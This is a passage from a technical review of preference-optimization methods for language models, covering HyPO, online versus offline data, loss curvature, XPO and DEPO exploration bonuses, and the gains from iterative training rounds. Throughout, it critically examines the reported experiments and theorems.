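Song and colleagues turned the argument into an algorithm, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, its loss is the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs plus a penalty on the KL divergence from π0, computed on responses the current model writes to some prompts. These responses need no labels or reward model. HyPO needs more computation than DPO because it generates text, but less memory than PPO. *The Importance of Online Data* proves in an appendix that an idealized version has the same kind of guarantee as online training under local coverage.

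They tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts with two Pythia models and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia, 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer than DPO to the starting model π0 and produced better summaries. The win-rate gain is clearer for the larger model, since the smaller model's results varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. The table reports each method at only one distance from π0, so we can't tell whether DPO with a larger β or earlier stopping would have done as well.

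In the chat experiment, DPO and HyPO were each used to train the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09, so the main effect of HyPO's unlabelled samples on that benchmark was to prevent a decline.

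HyPO still did worse than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues infer that their theory doesn't capture everything that makes online training work. They suggest that a learned reward may generalize better than a policy, as Swamy and colleagues later found.

### When the best responses are rare

If coverage explains the gap, fresh samples should matter most when the target policy is far from the starting model. Tajwar and colleagues varied that distance. In all their experiments, they scored responses with fixed rewards or a learned reward model, so the online runs never collected new human labels.

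The first experiment used a simulated problem in which each response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. One reward function peaked at tokens the starting policy rarely chose, the other at tokens it often chose. The total number of samples was fixed, but some runs drew them in many small batches from recent policies and others in a few large batches. The small batches worked better with both rewards, and their advantage was much larger when the starting policy rarely chose the best tokens.

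The test was repeated on language models with rewards that depended only on response length, and the policy was trained with PPO against a learned reward model. When shorter answers were always better, the starting model seldom wrote the best answers, and runs with fresher samples shortened their answers faster. When the best length was the average in the data, about 203, the freshness of the samples hardly mattered. In a third version, 95% of the responses in the preference data were cut to short random lengths, so the data no longer resembled the starting model's output. Fresh samples then helped even more.

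This is some of the best evidence that coverage helps explain the gap, because Tajwar and colleagues changed the coverage and the benefit of fresh samples changed with it. Coverage might also explain why the replay gap nearly vanished on Chat Arena, if good answers to those prompts were already common, although Tang and colleagues did not measure that. However, Tajwar and colleagues mostly plotted quality against the number of training steps, so a run with fresher samples may look better only because it changes the model faster. Tang and colleagues instead compared runs at equal KL divergence.

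Staleness also harmed some algorithms less than others. PPO did about as well with eight gradient steps per sample as with one. Best-of-n training, which imitates the best of several responses, improved with two steps per sample but got worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to a safeguard in PPO that ignores samples whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them.

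### Coverage depends on the loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, a paper at the ICML 2025 conference, give one reason why the same data can be good enough for one method and not for another. They bound the KL divergence between the target policy and the trained policy for a whole family of offline losses, including DPO and IPO. The main terms are

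√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2)·(Cε/c)

In this formula, ε is how far the trained policy's loss is above the minimum, and C is the coverage coefficient, the factor by which reward errors can grow from the training responses to the target policy's responses. R limits how far apart two responses' log-ratios can be, and c is the curvature of the loss, which is low when the loss is nearly flat. Since C always appears divided by c, a flat loss has the same effect as poor coverage.

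DPO's loss flattens as the winner and loser move apart. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on summaries and estimated c near the end of training at 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for the squared loss of IPO. DPO would therefore need a coverage coefficient about 3,000 times smaller than IPO's to get the same value of C/c. The last term of the bound contains e^R, and R reached about 73 for DPO and about 5 for IPO, so the bound is too large to guarantee anything for DPO.

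The training runs were consistent with this. DPO's summaries improved for about 2,000 steps and then became much worse, while IPO's peaked after a similar number of steps and stayed near that quality. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model from 2023, judged the summaries.

Curvature helps explain why plain DPO does badly on fixed data, but it can't explain the replay result, because Tang and colleagues used IPO. The theorem also assumes that a single policy can be best for every pair at once. IPO with deterministic labels violates that assumption in the example with gaps of 5, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that IPO succeeds there, even with good coverage.

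### Offline data that matched online training

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) make the strongest claim that offline data can be good enough. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO, KTO (which learns from single responses marked good or bad) and GRPO (a simplified relative of PPO). The offline data were UltraFeedback pairs written by other models and labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. In the online runs, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt and ArmoRM picked the best and worst. Online and offline runs used roughly equal numbers of pairs.

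Ordinary online training had win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Liu and colleagues then made two changes to the offline methods. They replaced the reference model at every step with the previous step's policy. They also limited each token's influence by clipping the ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model to between 0.22 and 4.48. With these changes, offline training on the same pairs matched online training for all three methods. The offline version of GRPO also ran more than six times as fast as the online one.

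The method did not work on every dataset. Liu and colleagues sorted the offline responses by average log-probability per token under the starting model. Training on the least likely quarter gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. In that quarter, the typical probability of a token was between 36% and 70%. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline data should stay close to the starting model.

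Liu and colleagues explain their success with prospect theory, a model of how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that training should use responses in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be, and that clipping approximates this. Their experiments can't test this explanation because a reward model supplied the labels and another AI model judged the answers.

The reference model offers a simpler explanation. Replacing it produced most of the improvement, and clipping without replacing it left offline training as far behind as before. The online runs also replaced their reference model, at the start of every round of about 32 steps, while the ordinary offline runs kept the original throughout. According to Kim and colleagues' result on updating the reference, each replacement weakens the total penalty for moving away from π0. The original comparison therefore changed both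 the source of the data and the strength of the penalty, and much of the online lead of 1.3 to 1.6 times may come from the weaker penalty. The AlpacaEval comparison reports win rates but not the KL divergence from the original model, so it doesn't show which policy was closer to the theory's target policy.

In a second experiment, on stale data, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when it sampled 64 times as many responses every 64 steps instead of fresh ones at every step. With their changes, the stale run caught up with the fully online run, and both solved about 59% of the test problems. They had to replace the reference model less often here, every 12 to 24 steps, because replacing it at every step made training collapse.

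These results are good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn as much from other models' responses as from its own. To test whether those responses also provide the coverage the theory requires, someone would have to repeat the comparison with the original reference policy in both arms and plot the results at equal KL divergence.

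## How many rounds are needed, and does deliberate exploration help?

An online learner also has a coverage problem in the first round, because it can label only responses that the starting model writes. The fifth prediction is that a few rounds of sampling and training are enough to overcome this problem. Theorists disagree about whether the learner can simply sample from its current model in those rounds or must deliberately sample responses it has little data on.

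### When sampling from the current model fails

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call ordinary online DPO "passive exploration" because new kinds of response turn up only by chance. They prove that it can fail, using an example with two possible responses. The better response has a reward of 1 and the worse one 0.5, and the reference policy π0 writes the better one with probability exp(−1/(8β)). As long as both responses in every pair are the worse one, the labels carry no information and every policy has the same DPO loss, so training can return π0 unchanged.

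With probability at least 1/4, this lasts for ½·exp(1/(8β)) comparisons, and suboptimality stays above 1/8 throughout. That is 6 comparisons at β = 0.05, 259 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01, so training runs with tens of thousands of pairs would be at risk only when β is close to 0.01. However, the proof uses constants chosen for convenience, and a larger difference in reward makes the problem appear at a larger β, such as β = 0.1 in the earlier example with one excellent response in 22,000.

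The conference version of the paper, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to any reference policy π0. For every π0, there is a reward function under which the only good response is the one π0 is least likely to write.

This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' theorem that greedy sampling is enough. Their guarantee contains a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β, and the example shows that passive sampling can't avoid such a factor in the worst case. The disagreement is about whether language models resemble the worst case. In the mathematics experiments of Xiong, Shi and colleagues, the starting model could already solve most of the training problems, so exploration had little room to help.

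### How XPO adds a bonus to DPO

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

L_XPO(π) = Σ (DPO loss on each pair) + α·Σ log π(ã|x)

Here ã is the response in each pair that came from π0, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Because training minimizes the loss, the new term lowers the probability of responses the learner has already trained on.

The closed form for the target policy shows why this amounts to optimism. It can be rearranged as β·log Z(x) = r(x,a) − β·log(π*(a|x)/π0(a|x)), where the left side is the highest value of the KL-regularized objective that any policy can reach on prompt x. If the labels fix a response's reward, giving that response a lower probability implies a higher value for this maximum. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, the bonus therefore selects the one that implies the highest rewards for responses nobody has compared.

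In the earlier example with responses A, B and C at β = 0.1, if the learner has compared A and B many times but has never seen C, the DPO loss is the same whether C's reward is 0 or 1.

| Assumed reward of C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 98.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 3.3% | 96.7% |

The second policy gives A and B lower probabilities, so any positive α favours it. The model then writes C almost all the time in the next round, and the labels show whether C is good. If C is bad, the model writes bad responses for one round.

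With this bonus, the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution covers the candidate policies, rather than on how well π0 covers them. In the two-response example, the coefficient that measures this coverage is at most 2 for any β. But the number of comparisons in the guarantee also contains the factor e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 55 for R = 1 and about 485 million for R = 5. Xie and colleagues also expect the loss to become harder to minimize as β falls, which is when exploration matters most.

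The guarantee also does not support stopping after a few rounds. The original XPO updates the policy after every comparison. The conference version proves that with large batches, the number of updates can grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, a coefficient of 2 and rewards up to 1, this is still about 200 rounds before logarithmic factors.

### What the XPO experiment found

Of the XPO paper's two versions, only the 2024 preprint includes a language-model experiment. Xie and colleagues started from the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model from *RLHF Workflow* and trained for three rounds at β = 0.1. A fixed 8-billion-parameter preference model supplied the labels. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same setup and α = 0.

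| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1% | 9.4% | 73.5% |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.3% | 19.2% | 77.8% |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.7% | 20.1% | 72.1% |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.3% | 24.9% | 72.9% |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1% | 18.7% | 76.6% |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.7% | 23.2% | 75.5% |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4% | 27.2% | 76.0% |

After three rounds, XPO led by about two points on both chat benchmarks and by three on GSM8K, but trailed by two on a truthfulness test. The table gives no error margins, but Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on the chat benchmarks, which is more than XPO's lead there. The conference version leaves out the experiment and describes the paper's focus as "purely theoretical".

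The experiment also used a very weak bonus, with α set to 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second, and zero in the third. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes on the log-probability of a response with a strength of β/2, or 0.05. If the code applies α as the formula does, that push is 5,000 times as strong as the first-round bonus. The final model trained without a bonus, so exploration could help it mainly through the responses that the earlier models wrote. Xie and colleagues also drew both responses in each pair from the current model, although their algorithm draws one from π0.

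### DEPO and other exploration bonuses

VPO (Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization) and SELM (Self-Exploring Language Models) are similar to XPO and appeared in the same week. Xie and colleagues report that exploration helped in both papers' experiments. VPO has a guarantee for linear rewards, but it depends exponentially on β, which XPO's guarantee avoids. SELM has no guarantee on the number of comparisons.

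Zhang and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2026, testing their own method, DEPO, alongside XPO and POPO, but not VPO or SELM. POPO, the method of *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), aims to remove the factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. All the methods trained for three rounds, starting from the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model that Xie and colleagues had used. One fixed reward model supplied both the labels and the reward scores below.

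| Method, after round 3 | AlpacaEval 2 | Average reward, AlpacaEval prompts | Average reward, held-out training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 36.1 ± 0.6% | −0.02 ± 0.19 | −2.36 ± 0.13 |
| XPO | 38.2 ± 0.7% | 0.64 ± 0.29 | −2.11 ± 0.34 |
| POPO | 40.1 ± 0.7% | 0.60 ± 0.23 | −2.02 ± 0.16 |
| DEPO | 41.6 ± 0.6% | 0.66 ± 0.21 | −1.94 ± 0.28 |

On AlpacaEval 2, XPO beats DPO by 2.1 points, almost the same lead as in the experiment of Xie and colleagues, and DEPO beats DPO by 5.4 points. The three exploring methods have indistinguishable average rewards on the AlpacaEval prompts. DEPO's average reward there is 0.68 higher than DPO's, which is about a fifth of what DPO gained from its third round. On the held-out prompts, DEPO's lead is about a third of DPO's third-round gain. An extra round of ordinary labelling would probably have helped more than the exploration bonus did.

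Zhang and colleagues don't explain what the error margins measure or how many runs they cover, and their other experiments suggest that the real noise is larger. They varied the strength of DEPO's bonus and measured average reward on the AlpacaEval prompts:

| Strength of the bonus | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | −0.02 |
| One tenth of the default | −1.06 |
| Half the default | −0.57 |
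| Default | 0.66 |
| Twice the default | −1.33 |

A very weak bonus should give nearly the same result as no bonus, but it scored a full point lower. In another experiment, DEPO with what appear to be the default settings scored 0.21 instead of 0.66. Differences this large between runs could explain DEPO's entire lead over DPO on average reward. Only the default bonus strength beat DPO, and choosing the best of four strengths also favours DEPO over an untuned baseline.

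DEPO's bonus depends on how unusual a pair is. It represents each response as a vector of 512 numbers computed from the language model's internal activations, and a pair's uncertainty is large when the difference between its two vectors points in a direction that past comparisons seldom covered. In principle, this steers sampling towards unfamiliar responses. However, the formula that Zhang and colleagues give for practical use puts the uncertainty inside a sigmoid, where a larger value usually makes the curve flatter and so weakens the bonus's effect. For a response whose probability hasn't changed, the bonus has less than half as much effect at an uncertainty of 2 as at 0. The formula also raises the probability of a response that their definition of the bonus would lower, which may be a sign error.

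The DEPO paper reports that DEPO's comparisons covered more directions than DPO's, with an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum for DEPO and 73% for DPO. These figures can't be right as defined. In the DPO data, the ten strongest directions hold 69% of the variation, which limits the effective dimension to 21 out of 512, or about 4%. The theoretical advantage is also doubtful. DEPO's regret bound improves on the worst case only if the comparisons vary by more than 1/d in each of d directions, but the paper assumes that no difference vector is longer than 1, which rules this out.

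A test on programming problems is closer to the theory, because the labels came from running the code instead of from a learned proxy. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model for three rounds. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% for DPO. XPO beat DPO by less than one point at every level. These results have no error margins. The starting model solved more of the hard problems (6.9%) than of the medium ones (3.8%), so the test set may be small or unusual.

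Zhang and colleagues also tested which models should generate the two responses in each pair. In the theorems of Wu and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues, one response is sampled from π0, partly because two responses from the current model can be too similar to be informative. In DEPO's third round, sampling both from the current model gave an average reward of 0.21, compared with −2.63 when one came from the previous round's model and the other from π0. But the second pairing also used an older model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling from π0.

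### What each extra round adds

The evidence that a few rounds capture most of the gain varies between studies. In the chat experiment of Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO gained less in each successive round. Their corrected version of REBEL added 7.1, 3.1, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2 points to the length-controlled win rate over five rounds, so 84% of its gain came in the first two. Both curves flatten, as the exponential-convergence theorem predicts, although the later gains are smaller than the benchmark's sampling error.

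In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the gains grew with each round. DPO's average reward on the AlpacaEval prompts rose by 1.9 in the first round, 2.7 in the second and 3.3 in the third. Its win rate was 78% after the first round, 87% after the second and 91% after the third, which looks like a plateau only because a win rate can't exceed 100%. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, DPO's second round added almost nothing on AlpacaEval 2, but the third added 3.7 points. Three rounds is the usual number in practice, and the reason seems to be convention and cost more than models ceasing to improve after that.

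Later rounds lowered scores outside the chat benchmarks. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, DPO's score on GSM8K fell from 77.8% after the first round to 72.1% after the second, below the starting model's score. XPO lost only about one point. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DPO's score fell slightly in every round, and XPO's fell slightly in the second and third.

Zhang and colleagues saw a drop on GPQA in the second round. Their table shows that XPO fell again in the third round, that no method regained its first-round score, and that DPO, which doesn't explore, had the largest second-round drop, at 2.1 points. These results don't support their suggestion that exploration causes a temporary setback from which all methods recover in the third round. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so changes of this size may be due to chance.

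Repeated training doesn't always lower the GSM8K score. Zhang and colleagues also ran three rounds of DPO from the same model, but with a different label source and different prompts, and the score stayed between 76.7% and 77.8%. The final *RLHF Workflow* model, also trained for three rounds, scored 78.6% when Xie and colleagues tested it.

In all of these experiments, only the policy changed between rounds. The model that supplied the labels stayed fixed, so its mistakes on the new responses went uncorrected. Gao and colleagues' optimistic estimate of the gain from extra rounds assumes that each round starts a fresh over-optimization curve, but there is no reason to expect that when the label source is fixed.

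### Why the gains level off

A plateau could mean that the model has reached the target policy or that each round has too few labels. In Kim and colleagues' theorem, the error after K rounds is at most the larger of two terms. One shrinks by a constant factor every round. The other depends only on the number of comparisons per round, because each round trains on the newest batch alone. Once the second term is larger, more rounds don't lower this bound, but bigger batches do.

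The policy that training approaches can also change from round to round. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that iterative DPO approaches the optimal policy exponentially fast in the number of rounds if the best response beats every other by a minimum margin. That condition suggests that the optimal policy here always writes the best response, unlike π*. Training would move toward such a policy if each round used the latest model as its reference. With β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 0.1 below the best would become e times less likely, relative to the best, in every round, and about 22,000 times less likely after ten. If results leveled off for this reason, the model would have collapsed onto a single answer.

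The remaining explanation is the label source. The best evidence for it comes from a long run by Raychev and colleagues, in which the policy's score from its own judge kept rising while its gold rating fell. Neither convergence nor small batches would produce that pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reward scores were still climbing steeply in round three, which suggests that their models had not reached the label source's target policy either. But the same reward model provided both the labels and the scores, so the climb doesn't show that true quality was rising as fast.

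Measuring how much the label source's score rises per unit of KL divergence from π0 would help to separate these explanations. At the target policy, a small further move away from π0 raises the score by β per unit, so a model still gaining more than β has not converged, even if its score from an outside judge is no longer improving. Xie, Kim, Zhang and their colleagues do not report KL divergence for each round, so their results can't show whether any of the models had reached its target.
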